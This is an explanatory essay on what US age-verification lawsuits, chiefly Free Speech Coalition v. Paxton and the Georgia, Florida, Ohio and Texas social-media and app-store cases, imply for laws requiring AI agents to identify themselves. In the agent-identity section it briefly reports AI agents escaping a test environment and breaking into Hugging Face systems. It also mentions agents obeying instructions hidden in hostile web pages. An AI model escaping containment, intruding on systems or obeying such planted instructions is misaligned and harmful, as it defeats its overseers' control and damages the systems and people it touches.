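# What age-verification litigation teaches about requiring AI agents to identify themselves online

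## What age checks and agent identity rules ask people to prove

Age-verification laws require websites, social networks and app stores to check users' ages before letting them in. Texas passed one for pornography sites in 2023, and by June 2025 at least 21 other states had similar laws, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Other laws, in the United States and abroad, cover social media and app stores. These laws have led to a series of lawsuits, leaks of identity documents and a great deal of evasion.

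A newer debate concerns AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions online, such as buying or posting, with limited supervision. Lawmakers and standards bodies are weighing identity mandates, meaning laws that would require an agent, or whoever runs it, to authenticate before acting or gaining access. Like age checks, these mandates would require visitors to disclose information before they can use a website. But the two kinds of rule require different facts, which limits how far the experience with age checks applies to agents.

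### Forms of age assurance

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Age verification is age assurance that relies on an authoritative record, such as an identity document. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), starts from the premise that age is one attribute of a person's identity, and that establishing it does not always require establishing the rest. A shop selling whisky, for example, only needs to know whether a customer is old enough to buy it. Whether the shop or anyone else learns more than that depends on the method used.

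In a document check, the user holds a driving licence or passport up to the camera and then takes a selfie. Software reads the document, compares the two faces and looks for forgeries, including AI-generated ones. Whoever runs the software can see the user's name, photograph and date of birth. A website that runs it gets more information than it needs, so a specialist company often does the check and tells the website only whether the user is old enough. At a January 2026 workshop at the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, Iain Corby of the Age Verification Providers Association recalled that pornography sites had encouraged such companies to step in because users would not give personal data to the sites directly. Using a specialist moves the sensitive data to a different company. Some newer systems run the whole check on the user's own phone.

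Face-based age estimation doesn't require a document. A model turns an image of the face into a mathematical map and estimates an age, and the website receives only the result. Corby, who speaks for the vendors, said the estimates are accurate to within about two years and the image is never stored. He also cited a figure from one vendor, Yoti, that its system correctly identifies 99% of children aged 6 to 12 as under 13. Errors matter most near the legal threshold, so sites add a buffer. A site selling alcohol to people over 21, for example, might require an apparent age of 25. A 23-year-old who looks under 25 then has to pass a second, stronger check, which will often mean showing a document. Teenagers may not have one. Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the same workshop that about three-quarters of American 16-year-olds have no driving licence.

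Inference uses information that people have already left behind. An email address that appears in car leases and credit applications probably belongs to an adult. A social network can look at a user's friends and posts, even the number of candles on a birthday cake. The method can seem unintrusive because the user provides nothing new, but the service has to study people's behaviour, and the method does not work for a newly opened account. Sources define the term differently. ISO/IEC classifies the analysis of behaviour as "estimation" and reserves "inference" for verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card, while Siegl put behavioural signals under inference.

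A phone or app store can also establish the user's age once and send each app a signal, typically an age band, so no app sees a passport. The drawback is how widely the signal is shared. ACT | The App Association, a developers' trade group with an obvious interest in the matter, objects that one US proposal, the App Store Accountability Act, would send every user's age category to every app in the store, including PigFlow, an app for managing pig farms.

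In the most protective designs, called "double-blind", the company that checks the age does not learn which site the user wants to visit, and the site does not learn who the user is. Cryptography can enforce this, for instance through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement such as "over 18" is true and reveals nothing else. The remaining problem is binding, which means tying the answer to the person holding the device. An adult can unlock a phone and pass it to a child. Corby noted that some phones also let the owner enrol a second face, which might be a younger sibling's.

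### Who is who when an agent buys a train ticket

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents deal directly with the outside world, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user, and that agents can work from vague instructions, unlike ordinary software.

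Suppose Ana tells an agent to get her from New York to Boston on Friday for under $80. The agent opens a ticket seller's website, compares trains, picks the 9:14 and pays with her saved card. Ana is the operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent and directs it (court documents often say "user"). The provider is the company that built or offers the agent or its underlying model. Thousands of other people may be running the same product at once. Each running copy has its own history and set of tools, and Chan and colleagues call each copy an agent instance. The ticket seller may see only an ordinary browser.

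One person can be both an agent's operator and its provider. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would let consumers send agents onto large platforms. Its June discussion draft counted anyone who runs an agent solely for themselves as a provider. If Ana runs open-source software on her own laptop, she holds both roles.

The ticket seller might want authentication, identification or attribution, which are easy to confuse. Authentication is proof that someone controls a credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key. It need not reveal a legal name, so the seller may learn only that today's visitor holds the same key as last week's. Identification is learning which legal person is behind the account or the agent. Attribution is tracing an action to the person responsible for it. If an agent reserves 400 seats and abandons them, the seller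 wants attribution, and can sometimes get it without identifying anyone beforehand. Chan and colleagues point out that internet service providers work this way. Websites see an IP address, and the provider that assigned it can share the subscriber's details in a criminal investigation.

An agent's provider can also be the one to identify it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment. About 700 agents had carried out the attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by an international group of researchers (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing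 the risks of agents.

### Four levels of agent identity

The table lists four levels of proof a law could require and what the company selling Ana her ticket would learn from each.

| Level | What the agent must show | What the ticket seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automation | That the visitor is software | A program wants a seat on the 9:14. Nothing about who built it or who sent it |
| 2. Provider | Which provider runs it | The program comes from a known company, which the seller can contact, limit or block. Nothing about Ana |
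| 3. Accountable operator | That some person or organisation answers for it, without a name | A real operator exists. There may be a route to her name through an intermediary or a court |
| 4. Named operator | The operator's legal identity, to the site or to the state | Ana's name or, if only the state receives it, perhaps a registration number that officials can match to her |

Ana's agent can disclose that it is software without revealing who she is. This disclosure lets the seller send software through a separate entrance with its own limits, and close that entrance in an emergency while people keep buying tickets. But a dishonest agent can hide that it is software, and the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs are unreliable.

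If an agent proves who its provider is, for example by signing each request with a cryptographic key, the seller has a company to complain to. The seller doesn't learn who Ana is, though the provider probably has her account details and could be made to produce them. This works well when a few large firms run most agents, but badly when Ana runs an agent on her own laptop. She would then be her own provider, and under Warner's draft she would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use the interfaces that large platforms would have to open, so level 2 can turn into level 4 for people who run their own software.

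Level 3 covers two designs. In the first, a credential reveals only that a real person is responsible for the agent. This helps stop one person from posing as many, but if nobody can recover the name, the seller has no one to sue, and the person is hardly accountable. In the second, called identity escrow, an intermediary holds the name, hides it from counterparties and releases it through a legal process. This gives the seller recourse, but it also creates a store of names that someone can steal or misuse, as document checks do. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask the intermediary for a name, and under what conditions.

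Naming the operator would change little about the train ticket purchase, since Ana pays by card and the seller may well get her name anyway. It would burden activities that people can now do without giving their names, such as reading a timetable, complaining in public about delays or looking up a clinic. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can expose people to harassment, hinder whistleblowing and discourage people from expressing new ideas. The risks also depend on who receives the name. If each website collects it, hackers have many databases to target. A state register keeps the name from the websites, but it may let officials connect a person to everything her agents do.

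### How American courts test such laws

In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the outcome of a case often depends on which test the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, a law must use the least restrictive means to serve a compelling interest. Courts usually apply it to laws that regulate speech because of its content, and the U.S. Supreme Court considers it effective only if almost no law survives it. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not use the least restrictive means. Evidence that filtering software on children's devices would work as well as age checks and burden adults less may therefore defeat a law under strict scrutiny but not under intermediate scrutiny. Plaintiffs can also bring a facial challenge,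 which claims that a law is invalid in general and not only as applied to one party. A facial challenge can stop a law before the state has fined anybody, but losing one does not necessarily settle every later dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Texas ruling left open whether the law might be unconstitutional in particular applications.

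### A fixed fact and a borrowed power

A person's date of birth is fixed and can't be transferred to anyone else, and anyone over 18 today will still be over 18 next year. One check can therefore remain valid for a long time, and the checker can delete the evidence. According to Corby, US state laws invariably require checkers to delete personal data as soon as they establish a person's age.

Ana lends the agent its authority. A full check would have to establish that this is the agent it appears to be, that Ana exists and that she authorised this kind of purchase. A delegation credential, a signed, limited and revocable statement that an agent may act for an operator, is meant to carry that information. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that existing standards handle a single step of delegation fairly well. When an agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which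 passes part of that to a third, no deployed standard can verify the whole chain. Handing your credential to someone else is the typical fraud in age checks, but agents are supposed to act on authority lent to them, so the seller has to determine whether that authority was lent or stolen.

An agent's authority can also be copied. The same model can run in any number of instances, with no equivalent of a fingerprint to tell them apart. Shared keys make this worse, because a log entry can then show which key was used but not which agent used it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys. The NIST project would deal first with agents inside a company's own systems, where these problems are easier to fix. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the ticket seller faces, for possible later work.

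If Ana revokes her agent's permission, the seller needs to know within minutes, so it has to repeat a check that would be done only once for age. Each query can reveal where Ana's agent is shopping to whoever answers it. Designers can aim for unlinkability, which means that two uses of a credential cannot be recognised as coming from the same holder, but a seller that cannot link two visits also cannot recognise an agent that cheated it last week. Accountability depends on records of past conduct, and Warner's draft would require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user, which is nearly the opposite of the deletion rule for age checks.

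An accurate age check settles whether a person is old enough, but even a perfect credential does not ensure that an agent will act as its user intended. An authenticated agent may still misread its instructions or follow new ones hidden in a hostile web page. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that results in a far more expensive room than the customer had in mind, and note that the bill has no rule for who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that responsibility must rest with a human or organisational principal, because AI has no legal status of its own, and that existing identity schemes can show that an agent is valid without tying it to anyone who is liable.

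## Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton: age checks on pornography sites

On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. In 1997 and 2004, the Court had sided with challengers to two federal laws on children and online pornography. The new ruling is the strongest American authority for making people prove something about themselves before they enter a website, so supporters of identity rules for AI agents have reason to cite it. How much it helps them depends on how far the Court's reasoning rests on children and pornography.

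### The Texas law

The Texas Legislature passed *H.B. No. 1181* (2023) in May of that year with a single vote against it. The law requires age checks by any business that knowingly publishes a website where more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors". This means material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows nudity or sex acts in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. Adults have a constitutional right to see much of it. Because the threshold is a proportion, the law covers a small site devoted to pornography but may not cover a huge social network that carries more of it in total.

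A site can check visitors' ages itself or hire a company to do it. Visitors show government-issued identification, or the checker looks them up in "transactional data" such as mortgage, education or employment records. The law also allows "digital identification", but Texas conceded that it had not issued any. Texas said the law allowed face scans, but the challengers said it did not.

Neither the site nor its contractor may keep identifying information, and each violation can cost $10,000. Running a site without age checks can cost $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in as a result. The state attorney general enforces the act, which gives users no right to sue if a site keeps their passport scans. The act also has no separate rule against passing the data to someone else before deleting it.

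A trade association, several site operators and a performer sued. A federal district judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to put filtering software on their children's devices. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed that decision two to one. It used rational-basis review, the most lenient test, under which courts uphold a law if legislators could have had any plausible reason for it. Both courts rejected another part of the act, which required sites to display warnings that pornography "weakens brain function", and the Supreme Court did not consider that part. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the age checks while the case continued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the requirement has applied since November 2023, so sites had been subject to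 it for well over a year when the justices ruled.

### Reno and Ashcroft

American law has treated sexual material differently for children since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who sold a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. States may treat material as obscene for minors, and keep it from them, even when adults have a right to buy it. Congress first tried to keep sexual material from minors online with the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages, such as by asking for a credit card.

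The U.S. Supreme Court struck those provisions down in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Eidelman (2025), one of the challengers' lawyers in the Texas case, explains in the article *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* why the age-check defence did not save the provisions. Most non-commercial publishers could not afford the checks, and the government had no evidence that the checks would stop minors from posing as adults.

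Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act. The law covered only commercial publishers, used almost the same definition of harmful material that Texas later adopted, and carried penalties of up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the law on hold by five votes to four. It applied strict scrutiny and found that filters on home computers would probably protect children with less harm to speech. Adults could turn a filter off and read what they liked without identifying themselves to anyone. Filters also worked on foreign sites, which by one witness's estimate supplied 40% of the material. A commission set up by Congress gave server-based filters a score of 7.4 for effectiveness, compared with 5.9 for age checks using an adult ID.

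*Ashcroft* left open the possibility of requiring age checks. The factual record was five years old, and the government could still try to meet its burden of proving at trial that nothing less restrictive would work. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority, and 21 years later he wrote the opinion that freed Texas from this burden.

### Why the burden on adults counted as incidental

Thomas started from *Ginsberg*, which had recognised a state's power to keep minors away from certain material. He reasoned that a state with this power may use the ordinary means of exercising it, such as asking for proof of age. Texans have to prove their age to get alcohol, tobacco, a lottery ticket or a tattoo, and to exercise some constitutional rights, such as registering to vote or marrying. Most states require age checks when people buy sexual material in shops, and the challengers conceded that those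 laws were "almost surely" valid. Thomas added that a shop clerk can at least look at a customer, which a website operator cannot. That was already out of date, since face-estimation software does roughly what the clerk does, and the parties were arguing about whether Texas allowed it.

The decisive step was Thomas's conclusion that, since the state may demand proof of age, nobody, adults included, has a right to see this material without first giving it. He accepted that adults have a right to the material itself and that an age check burdens that right. But he held that the law's direct target was viewing the material without proof of age, which the Constitution does not protect. The burden on adults was therefore "incidental", meaning a side effect of the law, and incidental burdens get intermediate scrutiny. He modeled this reasoning on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a man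 had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court held that Congress could forbid people to destroy draft cards even though the ban also stopped one form of protest.

Thomas also worried that applying strict scrutiny would endanger the in-store age checks that everyone took to be lawful, because by his count only one law had ever met that standard in a First Amendment case. But he rejected Texas's request for rational-basis review. Texas had admitted that it could not require visitors to produce an affidavit from a biological parent, and Thomas thought only a more demanding test would rule out such a requirement.

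Thomas distinguished the two earlier cases by arguing that the federal laws had been bans, whereas the Texas law only imposed a burden. Under the 1998 act, prosecutors could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age, and the publisher would have to raise the checks as a defence, but Texas has to prove that the site failed to check. He also argued that the justices of 1997 and 2004 could not have foreseen the modern internet. Two in five American households were online in 1999, and by 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

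### What the milder test allowed

Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to show that age checks were better than filters. Thomas assumed for the sake of argument that filters would work equally well or better, but upheld the law because Texas would protect children less effectively without it. The challengers also pointed out that children could still find pornography through search engines and social networks. Thomas answered that a state may deal with one part of a problem at a time. He did not decide whether the law allowed face scans, because documents and transactional data were acceptable methods even if something more private existed.

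Justice Thomas dealt with privacy in one paragraph. He reasoned that visitors have to give their information only to the site or its contractor, and that both have "every incentive" to assure users of their privacy. He acknowledged that pornography has always carried a stigma, but said this has never excused the industry from regulation. He added that some pornography sites have checked ages for decades, so the checks cannot be an insurmountable obstacle.

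This is the weakest part of the opinion. Thomas offered no evidence about how checking companies behave, and he did not cite the act's ban on keeping data, which would have been a better argument. A company with every reason to protect its records can still lose them to a hacker. The history of voluntary checks shows that some customers will put up with them, but not how many leave.

### Kagan's dissent

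Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Texas had a compelling interest and that children had no right to the material. She objected that Texas never had to show it needed to burden adults this much. Ordinary doctrine requires strict scrutiny, she argued, because the law makes it harder for adults to see material they have a right to see and applies based on what that material depicts. The Court had used that standard in four similar cases: *Reno*, *Ashcroft*, one about telephone sex lines and one about cable television.

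She also took the burden more seriously. Showing a card at the door of a club is different from telling a website who you are and what you want to watch. The operator might sell the information, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over under a subpoena, so some adults will stay away. Sites also have to pay for the checks, which the district court found cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors. Texas itself said the expense had driven one major operator out of the state.

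Kagan called the incidental-burden argument circular because the majority defined an adult's right to the material as already including the age check, and then found that the check did not directly restrict the right. She thought *O'Brien* did not help the majority because the draft-card law applied to anyone who destroyed a card, whether or not they meant to express anything, while the Texas law applies to websites only because of their content. She also rejected the distinction between bans and burdens, since the Court had applied strict scrutiny to the cable law even though it let adult channels broadcast from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and so did not ban them. She thought that making age checks a defence, rather than requiring the state to prove their absence, would matter only when a jury found the evidence evenly balanced.

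She left open whether Texas should win. If filters proved much less effective than age checks, a court would set them aside and ask whether some other kind of age check would work as well and intrude less. That inquiry would have given states a legal reason to prefer checks that reveal only an age over checks that reveal a name. The majority's test gives them much less reason to do so. It also let the Court avoid deciding whether a site must check ages for all its pages or only the explicit ones, and whether "harmful to minors" means harmful to a 17-year-old or to a toddler.

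Thomas replied that Kagan was assuming her own conclusion, that an adult's right includes freedom from age checks. He has a point, and it means neither side can settle the case by defining the right. That leaves tradition, which Thomas treated as a constitutional judgment by generations of legislators and citizens. But in the traditional check, a clerk glances at a card and hands it back. Thomas wrote that Texas "simply adapts this traditional approach to the digital age", and said little about whether uploading a passport is still the same practice.

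### The narrow reading and the broad one

Lawyers disagree about what else the ruling permits. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case (2025) argues that it permits very little. Thomas's reasoning applies only to material that a state may withhold from children but not from adults, and the Court has put only sexual material in that category. In 2011 it refused to add violent video games. Eidelman also reads the ruling narrowly, though as a lawyer for the losing side she has an interest in doing so. The opinion supports this reading. In a footnote, Thomas agreed with Kagan that burdens on fully protected speech get the same scrutiny as bans. Kagan's example was a law demanding identification from people who visit websites about the Supreme Court, and nothing in the majority's reasoning would spare that law from strict scrutiny.

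The *Harvard Law Review* cites a precedent as a reason not to be alarmed by the decision. In the 1970s the Court applied a milder test to zoning rules for adult cinemas, reasoning that the rules targeted nearby crime rather than the films. Scholars feared that governments would use this theory against all sorts of speech, but the Court has so far confined it to sexual content.

The broad reading starts from Thomas's remark that the Texas law is content-based in the same way as bans on defamation, fraud and incitement. The Congressional Research Service notes that a broad reading could apply intermediate scrutiny to any law aimed at unprotected speech, even if the law also burdened protected speech. Fraud would be an attractive target for such a law. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a commentary that the think tank AEI published within days of the decision, warned that the ruling could weaken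 speech rights unless lower courts limited it to its facts.

Lower courts have not settled the matter. Within two months, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had cited the ruling in applying intermediate scrutiny to a ban on referring minors for gender-transition treatment. But that law mainly regulated medical conduct, so the court could have reached the same test through *O'Brien* alone. Techdirt's *Judge To Texas* describes a December 2025 decision in which a federal judge applied strict scrutiny to Texas's app-store law despite *Paxton*. By July 2026, an appeals court had suspended his order, according to Ungovr, a website that tracks legislation. The narrow reading fits the text of *Paxton* better, but it will hold only if judges keep asking whether the speech is unprotected for somebody.

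### Whether agents fit the same reasoning

An age check tells a site whether the law allows it to admit a visitor. If the visitor is 15, the site must keep them out. For an agent's identification to serve the same purpose, there would have to be material that an adult may read herself but that the state may forbid her software to fetch, or that she may read only under her own name. The Supreme Court has recognised no such category.

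A legislature would more likely say that it was fighting fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect for anyone. But knowing who runs an agent does not reveal whether the agent is lying. If Ana's agent posts a complaint about a late train, readers can't tell from her name whether the train was late. Her name would help someone sue her afterwards, which is a real but different benefit. Thomas could argue that an age limit is unenforceable unless somebody checks ages, but states have long punished fraud without first taking every speaker's name.

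Tradition is more mixed, because it depends on what the agent is doing. Banks ask for proof of authority before they let one person manage another's account, and states license many people who do business on behalf of others. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2025 case in which the Sixth Circuit upheld a licensing law for online auctioneers under rational-basis review, because the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. That case is a closer precedent for an agent that buys and sells than a case about pornography. Reading and posting have no comparable history, since a person who sends a friend to buy a newspaper does not have to register the friend or give the newsagent a name.

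An agent law might not need the incidental-burden argument. Texas needed it because its law singled out websites by their content. Courts already apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that don't depend on content, and a rule covering all automated visitors, whatever they read or post, might well count as one. A government defending such a rule would then benefit more from how leniently the majority in *Paxton* applied that scrutiny. A state could require more revealing credentials than it needed, leave large gaps in coverage and answer privacy objections by pointing to companies' incentives to protect it. It would still have to explain why an agent reading a train timetable should give its operator's name, since a name is much less closely connected to preventing misuse than proof of age is to enforcing an age limit.

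A facial challenge to an agent law would also have to meet a rule that Thomas repeated: under the First Amendment, such a challenge succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. If most of the agents covered by the law are used for shopping, the law could survive even though it violates the rights of people who use agents to read or speak. Those people would have to bring their own cases.

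## Georgia, Florida, Ohio and Texas: age checks for social media and app stores

Most of what people read and post on social media is lawful, and children have a right to see much of it. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned material that states may keep from children, so it did not settle whether states can require age checks for other material. Several states have passed laws requiring them, and federal appeals courts have let Georgia, Florida, Ohio and Texas enforce theirs.

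Only the Ohio case produced a final judgment. The rulings in the other three states concerned preliminary injunctions, which block a law while a lawsuit continues. An appeals court can reverse an injunction because the challenger seems unlikely to win, or suspend it until the appeal is over (a stay). Either way, the state can enforce the law before any court has finally decided whether it is constitutional. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued in Georgia, Florida and Ohio. Another trade group and a students' organisation brought the Texas cases.

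| Law | Main requirement | What the courts did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, SB 351 | Social networks verify every user's age; under-16s need a parent's consent | Eleventh Circuit lifted the injunction, 15 October 2026 | Whether the law is constitutional; the case returned to the trial judge |
| Florida, HB 3 | No accounts under 14 on networks with "addictive" features; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit suspended the injunction in November 2025 and reversed it in October 2026 | A final judgment |
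| Ohio, Social Media Parental Notification Act | Parental consent for under-16s | Sixth Circuit ordered final judgment for the state, 18 June 2026 | No majority agreed on whether the law violates the First Amendment |
| Texas, SB 2420 | App stores verify every user's age; parental consent for under-18s | Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction in late May 2026; Supreme Court declined to step in on 6 July | Whether the law is constitutional |

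### Florida's law describes features, not subjects

Florida's HB 3 covers a social network if users can see each other's posts, algorithms use their data to choose what they see, and the site has at least one feature from a list that includes infinite scrolling, push notifications and auto-play video. The law applies only if at least a tenth of the site's daily users under 16 also spend an average of two hours a day on it. Florida can collect $50,000 for each violation.

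A trial judge blocked Florida's law in June 2025, but two of the three judges on an Eleventh Circuit panel suspended his order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). Judge Elizabeth Branch accepted that the First Amendment applies because the law restricts who may speak on social media. But she found the law content-neutral because it applies based on features and patterns of use, regardless of what people post, so she used intermediate scrutiny. The trial judge had suggested teaching parents to use existing parental controls. Branch thought Florida could reasonably conclude that this would work less well, since parents were not using them.

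Branch discussed adults mainly in two footnotes. She conceded that the law burdens their speech too, but relied on *Paxton*, which had described age checks as a "more modest burden" than a ban. She used *Paxton*'s estimate of the burden on adults without needing its argument about material that children have no right to see, so a ruling about pornography came to support a law about social media. People who criticise a governor may hide their names because they fear the governor, which is a different reason from the stigma of viewing pornography. This weakens one possible defence of her approach, that if an age check is a modest burden where the stigma is greatest, it must be modest elsewhere.

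In October 2026 the appeals court vacated and reversed the injunction, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. The ruling lifted the preliminary block on the law but did not end the lawsuit.

### Georgia and the missing list of websites

Georgia's law more clearly affects adults because it requires platforms to verify every user's age. NetChoice argued that this chills every Georgian's right to speak anonymously online, and a trial judge blocked the challenged parts of the law in June 2025. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed her decision because NetChoice had not supplied enough evidence for a facial challenge.

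The standard comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on how social networks moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the most obvious applications of the laws. A court has to work out everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and then decide whether there are a substantial number of those compared with the legitimate ones.

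In Georgia, NetChoice named nine of its members or their services, including Reddit, YouTube and the blogging site Dreamwidth. It did not give a full list of its members that the law covers, or name any other covered site that hosts unprotected speech. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes Judge Kevin Newsom: "We've learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way." The Supreme Court had faulted Newsom's court in *Moody*.

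Courts ask a challenger for examples that help the state because they can't tell what share of a law's applications is unlawful without also counting the lawful ones. Applying the law to a social network devoted largely to pornography, for example, would probably be lawful after *Paxton*, so a judge needs to know how many such networks exist.

The trial judge in Ohio reasoned, persuasively, that a list of covered websites was unnecessary because the law raised the same First Amendment problem at each of them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state attorney general. The poor fit between the rule and its purpose was the same for every charity, so the Court did not need to examine them one by one. A law that makes every adult pass an age check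 before using a site is similar. The comparison is weaker if some sites can check ages without learning names and others cannot, because the burden then varies from site to site.

### Ohio won without a majority opinion

Ohio's law requires social networks to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account, with fines that rise to $10,000 a day. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), three judges each wrote an opinion.

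Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny because the law's coverage depends on content. It exempts comment sections on established news sites, and it lists "child celebrities" among the signs that a site attracts children. He still upheld the law, finding that parental consent is a marginal burden aimed precisely at children's unsupervised use. Judge Kevin Ritz also applied strict scrutiny and would have struck the law down. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test but did not decide, because she thought NetChoice had failed to meet *Moody*'s requirements. Clay and Ritz therefore agreed on strict scrutiny, and Clay and Batchelder voted for Ohio, but only Clay concluded that the law satisfies the First Amendment.

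Clay's treatment of the evidence is open to criticism. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected California's limits on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could show at best a correlation with harm. Clay thought Ohio's evidence was stronger, citing an advisory from the US Surgeon General. But Batchelder pointed out that, according to the advisory itself, most of the earlier research was also correlational. In *Netchoice stories*, Masnick and Gellis also object that Clay used a single sentence to dismiss the difficulty of proving who a child's parent is.

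Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not sue on behalf of the children who use its members' sites. Clay's reason was a conflict of interest. One study estimated that six large platforms earn $11 billion a year from advertising to American children, so their trade association might demand access for children even when it harms them.

NetChoice is taking the case to the Supreme Court. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on 23 October that NetChoice had previewed its arguments in a filing but had not yet submitted its petition. In July, Calvert's *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026) called the Ohio ruling an unusual setback for the group, but it looks less unusual after NetChoice's October losses in Georgia and Florida.

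### Texas app stores, and rulings against the states

The Texas law applies to the widest range of speech, because app stores distribute everything from games to newspapers. Every user must prove their age, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's consent to download an app or buy something inside one. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, before it took effect. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door, then get a parent's consent before a teenager enters and again before the teenager buys a book.

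The Fifth Circuit suspended his order in late May 2026, according to Cobler and Nguyen's *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (2026). ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that the challengers then went to the Supreme Court, where Justice Samuel Alito turned them down on 6 July in two one-sentence orders. He gave no reasons. The trade group expected to argue its case before the Fifth Circuit in early August.

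A refusal of this kind is weak evidence of whether a law is constitutional. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let Mississippi enforce its social media law during an appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the challengers would probably win, but he agreed with the outcome because they had not shown that the balance of harms favoured them.

Trial judges have mostly ruled against the states. Branch's order lists seven other decisions, from Mississippi, Ohio, Texas, Utah, California, Arkansas and Georgia, in which judges found that a law depended on content, applied strict scrutiny and blocked some or all of it. She distinguished them by reasoning that Florida's law is content-neutral. Appeals courts have since overturned the Ohio and Georgia decisions. *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* (Calvert, 2026) also reports a NetChoice victory in Louisiana, which the state has appealed to the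 Fifth Circuit.

Challengers have done worse on appeal, and even their wins have not settled the First Amendment question. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), decided on 24 July, the Fifth Circuit kept part of a different Texas law blocked. That part required social networks to filter harmful material out of what minors see. The judges held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, and did not reach the First Amendment. They also rejected a challenge to the law's age checks, but those checks apply only to sites where more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors, and the Supreme Court had already upheld such checks in its own *Paxton* decision. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed an earlier NetChoice win in California. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s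 California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) quotes the court as unable to find a facial violation "on the record before us", which is close to what Newsom said in the Georgia case.

### What a challenger would now have to prove

Newsom asked for "hard facts" or, at least, enough briefing to make the comparison. In practice, a challenger would need to start by listing the services a law covers, including those outside its membership, and what people do on each. It would also have to admit that the state can probably regulate some of those uses.

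It would then need evidence about the checks themselves. *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say* (Manins, 2026) reports that Georgia's attorney general told the court that NetChoice's members already check ages in some places and that the costs are falling fast. NetChoice replied that compliance would cost more than some members can afford. A judge could settle the dispute with figures from each platform on which method it would buy, what the method costs and how many adults give up partway through. Testimony from people who would close a pseudonymous account rather than upload a licence would also help. The Ohio case had little such evidence because both sides agreed to do without experts and to skip discovery, the stage at which parties demand documents and question each other's witnesses.

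A single platform could also bring an as-applied challenge, which avoids the inventory because the platform argues only that the law is invalid for it. Dreamwidth looks like a good candidate because it doesn't use algorithms to sort what people read. But Clay wondered whether a site without such algorithms has any protected speech of its own. In his view, a platform gets First Amendment protection by selecting and arranging posts, so a plain forum might have to rely on its users' rights.

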